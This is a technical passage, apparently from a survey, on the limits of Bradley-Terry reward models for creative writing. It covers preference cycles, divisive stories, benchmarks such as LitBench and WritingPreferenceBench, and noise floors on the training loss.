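A developer might well want a writing model to produce stories like B, since every reader ranks B first or second, while 40% rank A last. But the standard loss puts B first without the developer deciding this, and only for a particular mix of comparisons. A different mix can change the scores even if readers' tastes stay the same. Without story C in the dataset, A would lead B by 0.41. With C included, A and B would have equal scores if readers compared them exactly twice as often as either other pair, and A would lead by 0.31 if they compared them ten times as often.

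Borda counts also don't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly rather not see information about grants for low-income students, while a minority needs that information badly. Leaving it out wins most comparisons, although including it would do more good on average. A strange story that 30% of readers love and 70% mildly dislike would lose in the same way. The researchers prove that no method can reliably recover the average strength of feeling from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

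Under this voting rule, readers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example, if more than a third of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall below 1.2 and A would come first.

### Cycles

If a third of readers rank the stories A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, in which a group's preferences form a cycle although no member's do. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that three labellers are enough to produce it. The same paper proves that scores can reproduce the majority's choices if and only if those choices contain no cycle, so no scores can reproduce them here. This requirement is weaker than the Bradley-Terry condition because it concerns only which story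 the majority prefers in each pair, not the percentage who prefer it. The 60/40 example meets this weaker requirement.

Each of the three stories wins one comparison with two thirds of the votes and loses the other by the same margin, so all three have the same total. The best Bradley-Terry model therefore gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.693, the same as that of a model that has learned nothing. A model that isn't limited to one score per story could predict two thirds for each winner and reach a loss of 0.637, because it could use information in the readers' choices that single scores can't represent.

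Real data would rarely be so symmetrical. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) splits a set of preferences into a transitive part, which comes from a score for each item, and a cyclic part made of loops. When the cyclic part is small, a single score per item represents the preferences well. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies a similar split to language models.

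### Adding spread and ties

A score gap of zero can mean that readers find two stories equally good, or that half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. One response is for the reward model to output a distribution of scores for each text, so that a divisive story gets a wide distribution and an unremarkable one gets a narrow distribution with the same centre.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two forms. In the first, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each text, and the probability that readers prefer A to B is

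Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, a close relative of the sigmoid. In the second, the model gives a probability to each of several fixed score values. They trained both on HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, without telling the model which. In the first form, the texts explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained on helpfulness labels alone and 77% with harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% with the two combined. The method had detected that the labels followed conflicting standards.

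They also used the distributions to choose answers cautiously. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their distribution cut this to 20.3% with the first form and 13.4% with the second, but accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two points. It is less clear that anyone would want this caution in fiction, because it favours stories that no group dislikes and would rank a strange story that 30% of readers love poorly.

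*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses a language model's ordinary word-predicting layer for the same purpose. The model reads one text and assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. The probability that the chosen text beats the rejected one is the sum of the probabilities of all rating pairs in which the chosen text's rating is higher. A distribution with two peaks can represent a story that some readers rate highly and others poorly. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which every text's distribution has the same single-peaked shape and only its position varies. But the paper also treats a wide distribution as a sign of model uncertainty, and a developer cannot tell from the width alone whether readers disagree or the model has not learned what they think.

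This method's 32-billion-parameter version averaged 68.5% over three benchmarks, compared with 64.3% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry model scored higher on PPE Preference, the benchmark based on people's votes between chatbot answers, at 68.3% against 63.9%. The two models started from different base models, so neither result isolates the effect of the distributions.

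Ties need a smaller change, which is to add a threshold t to the formula. Readers then prefer A with probability σ(Δ − t), prefer B with probability σ(−Δ − t), and otherwise call it a tie. With t = 0.5 and equal scores, the model predicts that 38% of readers will prefer each story and 24% will call it a tie. A fixed threshold doesn't distinguish stories that readers find equally good from stories that divide them, because the model predicts the same share of ties for every pair with the same score gap.

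Zhang, Wang and colleagues combined the two ideas. Their model outputs a mean and a variance for each answer. It treats a difference of less than 0.5 between two sampled scores as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. The researchers tested whether the model could identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, because they separated the scores of disputed pairs about as widely as those of pairs that everyone agreed on. The new model scored 0.62 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other. This ability is modest, but a developer could use it to find disputed pairs without paying several people to judge each one. The new model predicted which answer people chose about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models did, at 66.4% and 68.4% against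 66.3% and 68.3%.

### Preferences without a ranking

None of these changes is aimed at cycles. A model that reads both texts together and outputs a preference can represent them, but it needs a separate run for every pair, and its answer can change when the texts swap places. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with what they call a general preference model. It reads each text once and outputs a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version there are two numbers per text, u and v, and the log-odds that readers prefer A to B are

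u(A) × v(B) − v(A) × u(B)

If v is 1 for every text, the formula reduces to u(A) − u(B), the Bradley-Terry model. It can represent the cycle of three stories if u and v are coordinates that space the stories evenly around a circle with a radius of 0.89. Each story then has log-odds of about 0.69 against the next, a probability of two thirds, and the loss falls to 0.637. With enough numbers per text, the formula can represent any pattern of preferences.

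The researchers built four datasets with deliberate cycles in the preferences by switching between criteria such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of these preferences correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These gains must have come from something other than handling cycles, perhaps the extra numbers themselves, because RewardBench has only one pair of answers per prompt and so contains no cycles.

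They also trained policies with both kinds of model and had GPT-4-turbo judge the results. The policies trained with the general model won more often in all 12 comparisons, but they also wrote longer answers. After a correction for length, they did worse in 10 of the 12. These results are weak evidence that representing cycles leads to better writing.

A policy trained on cyclic preferences also needs a different goal, since no story is best. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats training as a game between two policies and looks for one that no other policy can beat more than half the time. For the three-way cycle, that policy writes each story a third of the time. For the 60/40 readers, it always writes A, which Bradley-Terry training ranks second.

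The same paper shows that maximising the average score can go against readers' preferences even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly true. Suppose one policy always writes stories that score 0, and another writes stories that score 10 one time in five and −1 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average score, 1.2, but readers shown one story from each prefer the first policy's story about 58% of the time.

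### A score for each group of readers

In the 60/40 example, giving the reward model each reader's group as an input solves the problem. The model can then score the stories separately for each group, and each group's ranking is consistent. Marco and colleagues divided readers into a mostly lay group and a mostly expert one, which suggests that such groups exist for fiction.

When nobody has recorded the groups, a mixture model may be able to infer them. It assumes that each comparison comes from one of several hidden sets of scores, and estimates the scores and the size of each group together. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a mixture of Bradley-Terry models to explain why a language model's own choices can form cycles when pooled over many samples. The mixture recovers several consistent orderings behind those choices.

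Anonymous pairwise data may not contain enough information to identify groups of readers with different tastes. Suppose half of the readers rank three stories A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A, so the pairwise data can't distinguish the two cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that pairwise preferences cannot identify hidden types of annotators in general, and that rankings of at least three texts are necessary. A developer can get such rankings by asking for them, or by having each reader compare several stories for the same prompt and recording who made each choice.

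A policy needs one reward for each story, so a developer with group scores must decide which group's score to use, how to weight the groups, or whether to tell the policy which readers it is writing for.

### How common cycles are

*Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* reports the most detailed measurement, from an experiment in which nearly 200 people chose the face they liked more from every pair in a set of 20. The 20 faces make 1,140 groups of three. On average, a person's choices formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in 53 of these, or 4.7%. Random choices would have produced about 285 cycles. When everyone's choices were pooled, the majority's preferences were inconsistent in only two groups of three, no more than chance would explain.

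The percentages fitted the model less well. Under Bradley-Terry, if A beats B and B beats C, A's lead over C must be at least as large as the larger of the other two leads. In 17.5% of the groups of three, it was smaller. Some of these failures must be sampling error, because with about 200 votes per pair the percentages are uncertain by several points. Even so, the experiment supports a single ranking of the faces better than it supports precise gaps between them.

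*Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also describes violations of consistent ordering as relatively scarce, citing an analysis of several human and animal datasets. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied voting rules to 33,000 conversations in which people had compared 20 chatbots. The rankings mostly matched those from Elo ratings, but one method found a cycle among some of the lower-ranked models. That result is about average preferences between chatbots, which could hide cycles among individual texts.

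AI judges, which often supply labels in place of people, vary more. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), three AI judges compared long answers to factual questions. GPT-4o produced cycles 4.7% of the time, Llama 4 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 15.3%. Random choices would produce them 25% of the time. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites a finding that AI judges produce cycles more often when the items are closer in quality.

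Judging faces, chatbots or factual answers differs from judging fiction. A face takes a moment to judge and has fewer separate aspects than a story, so cycles may well be more common among stories. To find out, researchers would need at least three stories per prompt and readers to compare every pair of them, with enough readers per pair to tell a real cycle from noise.

### The case for a single score

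If pooled preferences between stories resemble those between faces, cycles are a minor problem, and a developer loses little by using a model that cannot represent them. The alternatives have not yet clearly done better on ordinary data. Adding a variance left accuracy unchanged, and the general preference model's gain shrank to 1.3 percentage points with the larger base model. A single score also takes little computation, whereas a general preference model must compare a story with a set of others and average the results before it can reward that story. In a balanced cycle, that average is the same for every story.

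Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores rank texts by readers' average strength of feeling if readers' deviations from that average are independent from text to text and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for every text. Readers can then disagree a great deal without distorting the order. These conditions are plausible for stories of a similar kind, where most disagreement comes from mood, attention and small differences in taste. They fail when some stories are much more divisive than others, as experimental fiction, dialect and dark humour are likely to be.

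## What models learn from preferences about creative writing

Fein and colleagues built LitBench, a dataset of labelled story pairs, from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a prompt, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the stories they like. Developers can use these votes to label thousands of story pairs instead of paying readers to compare them. *StoryAlign* (2026), a study of story reward models, describes LitBench as the first standardised benchmark and paired dataset for preferences in creative writing.

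### From votes to pairs

Upvotes are not comparisons. Someone who upvotes one story may never have read the other, and a story posted within an hour of the prompt can collect more votes than a better one posted the next day. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only a small part of the forum's million-plus stories. They dropped any story with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens. They then paired stories for the same prompt under two conditions:

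- The gap in votes had to be at least a quarter of the winner's total.
- The winner had to be the story posted later, so that it won despite having had less time to collect votes.

After these steps, the winner was the longer story in 65.25% of pairs, so a reward model could have learned to prefer longer stories instead of learning anything about writing. To prevent this, the researchers sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length, then discarded pairs until winners were longer by a given amount about as often as they were shorter by the same amount. On the balanced data, always picking the longer story scores 50%. But some longer stories probably got more votes because they had room to develop a character or a plot, and a filter based on length can't separate those from stories that are merely long.

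The resulting training set has 43,827 pairs of stories posted before 2023. The test set has 2,480 pairs from 2023 onwards, so its stories are less likely to have been in a language model's pretraining data. The test stories average 550 words.

To test whether filtering was worth the lost data, Fein and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry models on two larger, less filtered sets. The first had 395,000 pairs and no rule about posting time, and accuracy levelled off at about 65%. The second had 1.03 million pairs and kept the posting-time rule but not the length balancing. Accuracy levelled off at about 70%, and the model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. The same kind of model was more accurate when trained on LitBench's training set, which is 9 times smaller than the first set and 23 times smaller than the second.

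The test pairs had passed the same filters as LitBench's training pairs, so a model that scored long stories higher was bound to do badly on them, and the length result is partly a product of the test. The posting-time result is more informative. A reward model receives no posting times, so its lower accuracy suggests that many of the extra labels reflected how long a story had been visible rather than how much readers liked it.

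### Accuracy on held-out stories

Fein and colleagues compared models trained on LitBench with untrained judges, meaning general-purpose language models that received both stories and a request to pick one:

| Judge | Trained on LitBench | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | yes | 78% |
| Generative model that answers with one letter | yes | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 73% |
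| Generative model that reasons first | yes | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | no | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | no | 58% |

A Llama model of the same size went from 58% as an untrained judge to 78% as a trained reward model. This is good evidence that the votes contain a learnable pattern, but weaker evidence that the pattern is literary quality. The researchers tried several prompts for the untrained judges, including some that asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, and kept the best one for each model family. Some of the untrained judges may therefore also have been predicting popularity.

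Surprisingly, written reasoning lowered the trained generative model's accuracy from 78% to 72%. The fault may lie with the explanations it learned to imitate rather than with reasoning in general, since GPT-4.1 wrote them and itself reached only 70% on the test. Accuracy with reasoning also rose with model size, to 74%, while the version that answers with one letter hardly improved. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) adds that this result does not establish how well reasoning judges work as training signals.

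### What the votes reward

Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs themselves. Winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. In the winning story for a prompt that asked for a twist in 50 words or fewer, a singer parts velvet curtains, performs to thunderous applause and bows, then opens the "microphone" and washes her hair with the shampoo inside. Losing stories often felt dry or confused the reader by introducing too many characters. Some also had grammatical errors, but these did not distinguish them from winning stories.

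The researchers also looked for patterns automatically. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down the difference between two texts into a few active features, and had a language model describe each feature from examples. A simple linear model then predicted the winner from the 32 features. A positive weight means that stories with more of the feature tended to win:

| Feature | Weight | Share of pairs |
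|---|---|---|
| Main character's detailed inner thoughts | +0.178 | 27% |
| Story refers to itself as a story | +0.157 | 11% |
| Witty, ironic or darkly funny dialogue | +0.139 | 12% |
| Warm family relationships | +0.107 | 26% |
| Sudden shift from despair to hope | −0.073 | 5% |
| Dialogue used mainly for exposition | −0.074 | 11% |
| Long passages of world-building | −0.084 | 11% |
| First-person narration focused on the narrator | −0.288 | 27% |

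The linear model's largest weight counts against first-person narration, while its largest positive weight favours detailed inner thoughts. Many stories presumably have both, so neither weight means much on its own. The model was right 61.2% of the time, so a reward model that is right 78% of the time must use a great deal of information that these features don't capture.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of readers' taste people can put into words. They collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including votes on r/WritingPrompts. For each field, they trained one model on the texts and another only on the texts' scores against written criteria. For the r/WritingPrompts stories, the most predictive criteria included deliberate contrasts of image and tone, a rhythm that works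 when read aloud, and small tensions that keep people reading.

The researchers report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with 0.5 for guessing. The criteria model's AUC rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144, and they estimate that unlimited criteria would raise it only to 0.668. The model trained on the texts reached 0.79, but its AUC fell towards 0.73 when the researchers removed the influence of 70 cues unrelated to quality. This suggests that about a fifth of its advantage over guessing came from such cues. LitBench's filters deal with posting time and length, but other cues of this kind may still contribute to the 78%.

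Even at 0.73, the model trained on the texts beat the one that used criteria. Separate criteria for each subgenre did not close the gap, so differences between what horror and romance readers want do not fully explain it. Two annotators examined texts from several fields that the first model rated highly and the criteria model did not. They most often noted clear writing, a twist or novelty, much as Fein and colleagues had in winning stories. When several stories answered the same prompt, the model trained on the texts also picked the community's favourite more often, by 6.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 10.7). These results favour learning from preferences over writing a rubric. They also mean that a developer can't fully describe what the reward model rewards.

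### New stories and individual readers

During policy training, a reward model scores stories the policy has just written, not old forum posts. Fein and colleagues therefore tested their best Bradley-Terry model on new stories, using GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to write 64 for each of 40 LitBench prompts. The model scored the stories, and 46 crowd workers compared the highest- and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. The workers chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time.

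A good judge should easily tell the best of 64 stories from the worst, but under the Bradley-Terry formula, 56.4% corresponds to a score gap of only 0.26. One likely reason for the weak result is that the reward model was trained only on human stories, and stories by a single language model probably differ from one another in other ways. Another is that a Reddit label combines many readers' votes, while each crowd worker's choice reflects one person's taste on one occasion.

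*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) gives an idea of how much taste varies between readers. Trained writers and AI models each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of an acclaimed author. Then 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared the excerpts in pairs, without knowing who had written which. Agreement (kappa) on writing quality was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers. On faithfulness to the author's style, it was 0.58 and 0.10.

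These figures limit how well any model can predict one reader's choice. Suppose a share p of readers prefer the more popular text in a pair. A perfect model always picks that text and is right with probability p. Two random readers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If each option gets about half of the choices overall, kappa is the average of (2p − 1)² over all pairs, and it follows that

highest possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √kappa) / 2

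This gives a limit of about 64% for the general readers' judgments of quality and about 82% for the trained readers'. The limits rise by a few points if one option is more popular overall. Fein and colleagues' crowd workers judged different texts, so the 64% limit does not apply to them exactly, but 56.4% looks less poor when compared with a limit in the sixties than with 100%.

The two groups in the excerpt study also disagreed with each other. When the AI models had only instructions and examples, trained readers chose the AI excerpt for quality about a quarter of the time, while general readers chose it more than half the time. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI excerpts, trained readers 58% of the time and general readers 70%. Marco and colleagues describe the same split in earlier research, where lay readers often preferred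 AI texts, in one case even to Shakespeare, while experts consistently favoured human ones. A reward model trained on general readers' choices could therefore give high scores to writing that experts reject.

### Learning from expert edits

A developer who wants expert taste can ask experts to edit a text instead of choosing between two. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) describes LAMP, a dataset built this way. Eighteen writers with formal training in creative writing edited 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. They made 8,035 edits and assigned each to a category. Awkward wording accounted for 28%, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The proportions were similar for all three models.

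Each edited paragraph yields a preference pair, with the edited version chosen and the draft rejected. Both versions tell the same story, so the label mostly reflects how the writing changed. But the experts did not fully agree on what needed changing. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, the passages they marked overlapped by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by only 0.23 when the category also had to match. In a separate test, experts ranked a draft, a version edited by a writer and a version edited by AI. Their agreement was 0.505 on a different scale from 0 to 1, and they ranked the writer's version first 65% of the time.

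*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) uses LAMP to train the Writing Quality Reward Model without the Bradley-Terry loss. The best version learns both to predict the score from 1 to 10 that a writer gave a paragraph and to choose the better of two paragraphs. The scores had to be corrected first because one writer's median score for the unedited drafts was 7 and another's was 2. Training only on comparisons would have avoided this problem, but a Bradley-Terry model may be a poor fit for pairs that consist of a draft and its edited version.

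To check the model's scores, the researchers generated 100 drafts and 20 AI-edited versions of each. Nine professional writers then ranked three texts at a time: the draft, a randomly chosen edit and the edit that the reward model scored highest. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best. The writers agreed with the reward model on 66% of comparisons. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than 3 points. These gaps are in rating points, so they aren't comparable to Bradley-Terry gaps, which are in log-odds and would predict 95% for a gap of 3.

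This result is better than the 56.4% for LitBench, but the comparison isn't fair because the judges here were trained writers, who tend to agree more than crowd workers do, and the texts were paragraphs of the kind the model had trained on.

### Two reward models on the same tests

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu also assembled a benchmark from five existing datasets, and Fein and colleagues later ran their best LitBench model on it. The results show how much depends on the training data. The table also includes Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, and Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text that has no training in judging quality:

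| Test set | What each pair compares | LitBench model | Writing Quality Reward Model | Skywork (8B) | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Published author and AI imitation | 50.2% | 99.8% | 90.3% | 100.0% |
| Style Mimic | Published author and student imitation | 66.8% | 67.3% | 34.0% | 47.3% |
| LAMP-test | AI drafts, unedited or edited by AI or a writer | 47.8% | 72.6% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
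| Art or Artifice | New Yorker stories and AI versions | 47.2% | 80.6% | 68.1% | 72.6% |
| LM Arena | Two AI answers to a creative request | 53.8% | 51.0% | 55.8% | 48.4% |

The LitBench model is near chance on four of the five sets. The exception is Style Mimic, the only set in which people wrote both texts, as they did in LitBench. On Synthetic Mirror, the model could not tell paragraphs by authors such as Alice Munro and Annie Ernaux from imitations by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The forum pairs it learned from included no AI-written stories, so they would not have taught it to make this distinction.

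The Writing Quality Reward Model averages 74.3% over the five sets, but its accuracy varies widely between them. On Synthetic Mirror it is almost perfect, but so is the AI detector, so a model could reach this score by recognising machine-written prose. The researchers also assumed, without having readers compare the pairs, that the published author's paragraph was better. They made the same assumption for Style Mimic. LAMP-test is more convincing, because all its texts began as AI drafts and three professional writers ranked them. There the reward model leads the detector by 16 points. On LM Arena, where ordinary users voted for the better of two chatbot answers, the reward model is no better than chance, and no other judge in the benchmark passed 60%.

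Language models that had not been trained on these preferences did badly on many of the pairs. In Synthetic Mirror, GPT-4o chose the published author over the AI imitation only 7.5% of the time, which confirms earlier findings that AI judges tend to prefer AI text. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised this to 39.5%.

### WritingPreferenceBench

Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about scalar reward models in *Beyond Correctness*. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. ByteDance Seed and the research community M-A-P first released it in October 2025. To test taste alone, the researchers tried to remove pairs that a judge could settle by spotting an error.

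Twenty language models wrote answers to requests in 51 categories, from fantasy and poetry to product reviews and meeting minutes. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the request. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair of answers entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which answer was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and a check found no confounding factor such as a large difference in length.

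Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% across English and Chinese, and fourteen untrained language models averaged 53.9%. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a generative reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing, reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models may need explicit reasoning to judge subjective quality. Several details in the paper's results weaken this conclusion.

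The 81.8% is the best result of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, not the average for generative models. The benchmark included two other generative models from the RM-R1 series, which also reason before they choose, and they scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Averaged over all three models and both languages, the generative models reached 64.6%, so their lead over the scalar models was about 12 points, not the 29 that the paper highlights. The best scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English, level with the 14-billion-parameter generative model at 62.5%. Reasoning first can't by itself explain why RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B did so well, since all three generative models do it.

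The scalar models were also a poor choice for the test. Three were general-purpose reward models, and the fourth, AceMath-7B, was built to judge solutions to math problems. None had been trained on the preferences of the benchmark's annotators. Their results show that reward models built for other purposes don't transfer well to creative writing, as Skywork's uneven scores in the previous table also suggest. A scalar model might still be able to learn the task.

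The data probably contain a mistake as well. In English, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have the same accuracy in seven of the eight genres, the same average of 46.8% and the same standard deviation. In the remaining genre, their accuracies are 48.0% and 49.0%. Two models that differ in size, base model and purpose are unlikely to match this closely, so one row is likely a copy of the other. If so, the 52.7% average is unreliable, and so is the claim that a 27-billion-parameter scalar model is no better than the smaller ones.

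Accuracy scores are more reliable for the larger genres than for the smaller ones. Ying and colleagues emphasize how much each model's accuracy varied between genres, with AceMath-7B falling to 18.2% on Chinese poetry. But nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there are only about 11 pairs. With so few, a model that guesses would often score below 35% or above 65%. English scriptwriting, where several models scored 21.7%, seems to have 23 pairs.

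Length is a problem here too. The paper describes the texts in each pair as matched for length, but the lengths it reports do not fit that description:

| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| English: mean length | 1,450 words | 840 words |
| English: median length | 962 words | 792 words |
| English: standard deviation | 1,802 words | 593 words |
| Chinese: mean length | 1,874 words | 1,458 words |
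| Chinese: median length | 1,341 words | 1,219 words |

The paper interprets the wider range of lengths among the chosen texts as a sign that creative work varies in length, while mediocre work follows a formula. That may be true, but a judge could also gain accuracy by favouring longer texts. A rule that always picks the longer text would have scored 65% on LitBench before balancing. The paper does not report that rule's score for its own data, so it is unclear how much of the 81.8% reflects taste.

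Newer judges have not done much better on this benchmark. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested eight untrained configurations, including GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 263 of its pairs. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 64%, and averaged 57.8% with a written rubric and 57.7% without one. Swapping the order of the two texts changed which one Kimi-K2.6 preferred on 10.6% of pairs, compared with 46.0% for GPT-5.2 and 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini. A scalar reward model cannot make this error because it scores each text separately.

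### Why the two benchmarks seem to disagree

LitBench appears to show that scalar models can judge stories and that reasoning hurts, while WritingPreferenceBench appears to show the opposite on both counts. Scalar accuracy differs because only the LitBench model was trained on votes like those it was tested on. Fein and colleagues trained it on tens of thousands of votes from one forum and tested it on later votes from the same forum. The scalar models in WritingPreferenceBench had to predict the taste of annotators whose judgments they had never trained on, about texts in dozens of genres. Small models without matching training also did poorly in LitBench, with accuracy of 58% to 60%. The LitBench model's own accuracy fell to about 50% when it was tested on AI-written text instead of stories from the forum.

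The two studies of reasoning tested different things, so their results don't truly conflict. Fein and colleagues took a model that already did well with one-letter answers and taught it to imitate another model's explanations. Ying and colleagues compared finished models that differed in their training data and base models as well as in whether they reasoned. A direct test would be to train a scalar model and a reasoning model from the same base on the same preferences, then compare them on new pairs from the same annotators. WritingPreferenceBench, with 1,800 pairs, is probably too small to provide both the training data and a good test set.

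The source of the comparisons therefore matters to a developer at least as much as the type of reward model. A model trained on votes on human-written stories learned to predict such votes, while one trained on expert edits of AI paragraphs learned to judge AI paragraphs roughly as experts do. A policy writes AI text, and its style shifts during training. The most relevant labels would come from the readers the developer wants to please, comparing stories by that policy, with enough judgments per pair to separate shared taste from individual taste.

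## When the loss will not fall

Training normally starts near the chance loss of 0.693, and then the loss falls. Sometimes, after thousands of pairs, the loss is still about 0.69 and the accuracy about 50%. The code may be faulty, or readers may disagree so much about these pairs that no model could do much better. The developer has to find out which before changing anything, because adjusting the learning rate won't help if the labels are nearly random.

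### How low the loss can go

Suppose a share p of readers prefer the more popular text in a pair. The best possible model predicts exactly p. Its loss is −ln p when a reader picks the popular text and −ln(1 − p) when a reader picks the other, so on average it is

noise floor = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

| Readers who prefer the more popular text | Lowest possible loss | Score gap between the two texts | Average of chosen minus rejected |
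|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.325 | 2.20 | 1.76 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

The last column is lower than the one before it because some readers choose the less popular text, which makes the gap for that label negative.

With 60% agreement, a perfect model's loss is only 0.020 below chance, which is hard to see on a training curve. By default, Hugging Face's widely used training library TRL processes eight pairs per step on each device and logs the average loss every ten steps, according to the company's *Reward Modeling*. On one device, each logged value therefore averages 80 pairs and has sampling noise of about 0.022, so a perfect model's curve could look flat. Accuracy is easier to read because, on 1,000 held-out pairs, a perfect model scores 10 points above chance with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

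Real pairs are not all equally disputed. If readers are unanimous on half the pairs and split 60–40 on the rest, the average majority is 80%, but the floor is 0.337 and not 0.500. Developers rarely know p for each pair, but they can have two readers judge the same pairs and count how often they agree. If that rate is a, the floor lies between two limits:

- 2(1 − a) × 0.693, if readers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others
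- the formula above with p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2, if every pair is equally disputed

Agreement rates from earlier sections give very different floors. The calculation for the two rows based on kappa assumes that each option wins about half the time.

| Readers and task | Source of the agreement rate | Two readers agree | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, stories by closely matched models | *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | 51.9% | 0.667–0.674 |
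| General readers, quality of excerpts | *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* | 54% | 0.636–0.651 |
| Readers with writing degrees, quality of excerpts | *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* | 71% | 0.404–0.467 |
| Labellers, chatbot answers | Ouyang and colleagues | 72.6% | 0.380–0.446 |
| Experts, a newly trained model against a small baseline | *Rubric Curriculum RL* | 76.8–84.8% | 0.21–0.39 |

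A held-out loss of 0.67 would be about as good as possible on the students' labels and a clear failure on the experts'.

These floors apply when each label is one reader's choice. If seven readers judge a pair and 60% of all readers prefer one text, the majority of the seven will pick that text 71% of the time. Using the majority's choice as the label would lower the floor from 0.673 to 0.602.

### Flipped labels

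Labels can also be wrong by accident. Suppose 90% of readers prefer the popular text, but 20% of labels are flipped at random. The popular text then wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons. The loss floor rises from 0.325 to 0.573, and the best-fitting score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The best-fitting scores still rank the popular text first, as they would at any flip rate below 50%.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained Bradley-Terry models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers, after swapping the labels on 0% to 50% of the pairs. The average gap between the two answers' scores halved when 16% of labels were swapped for the small model and 33% for the large one. Accuracy fell much more slowly. The small model lost only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, and its accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped. Random labeling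 mistakes at ordinary rates therefore can't explain an accuracy of 50%, at least with this much data.

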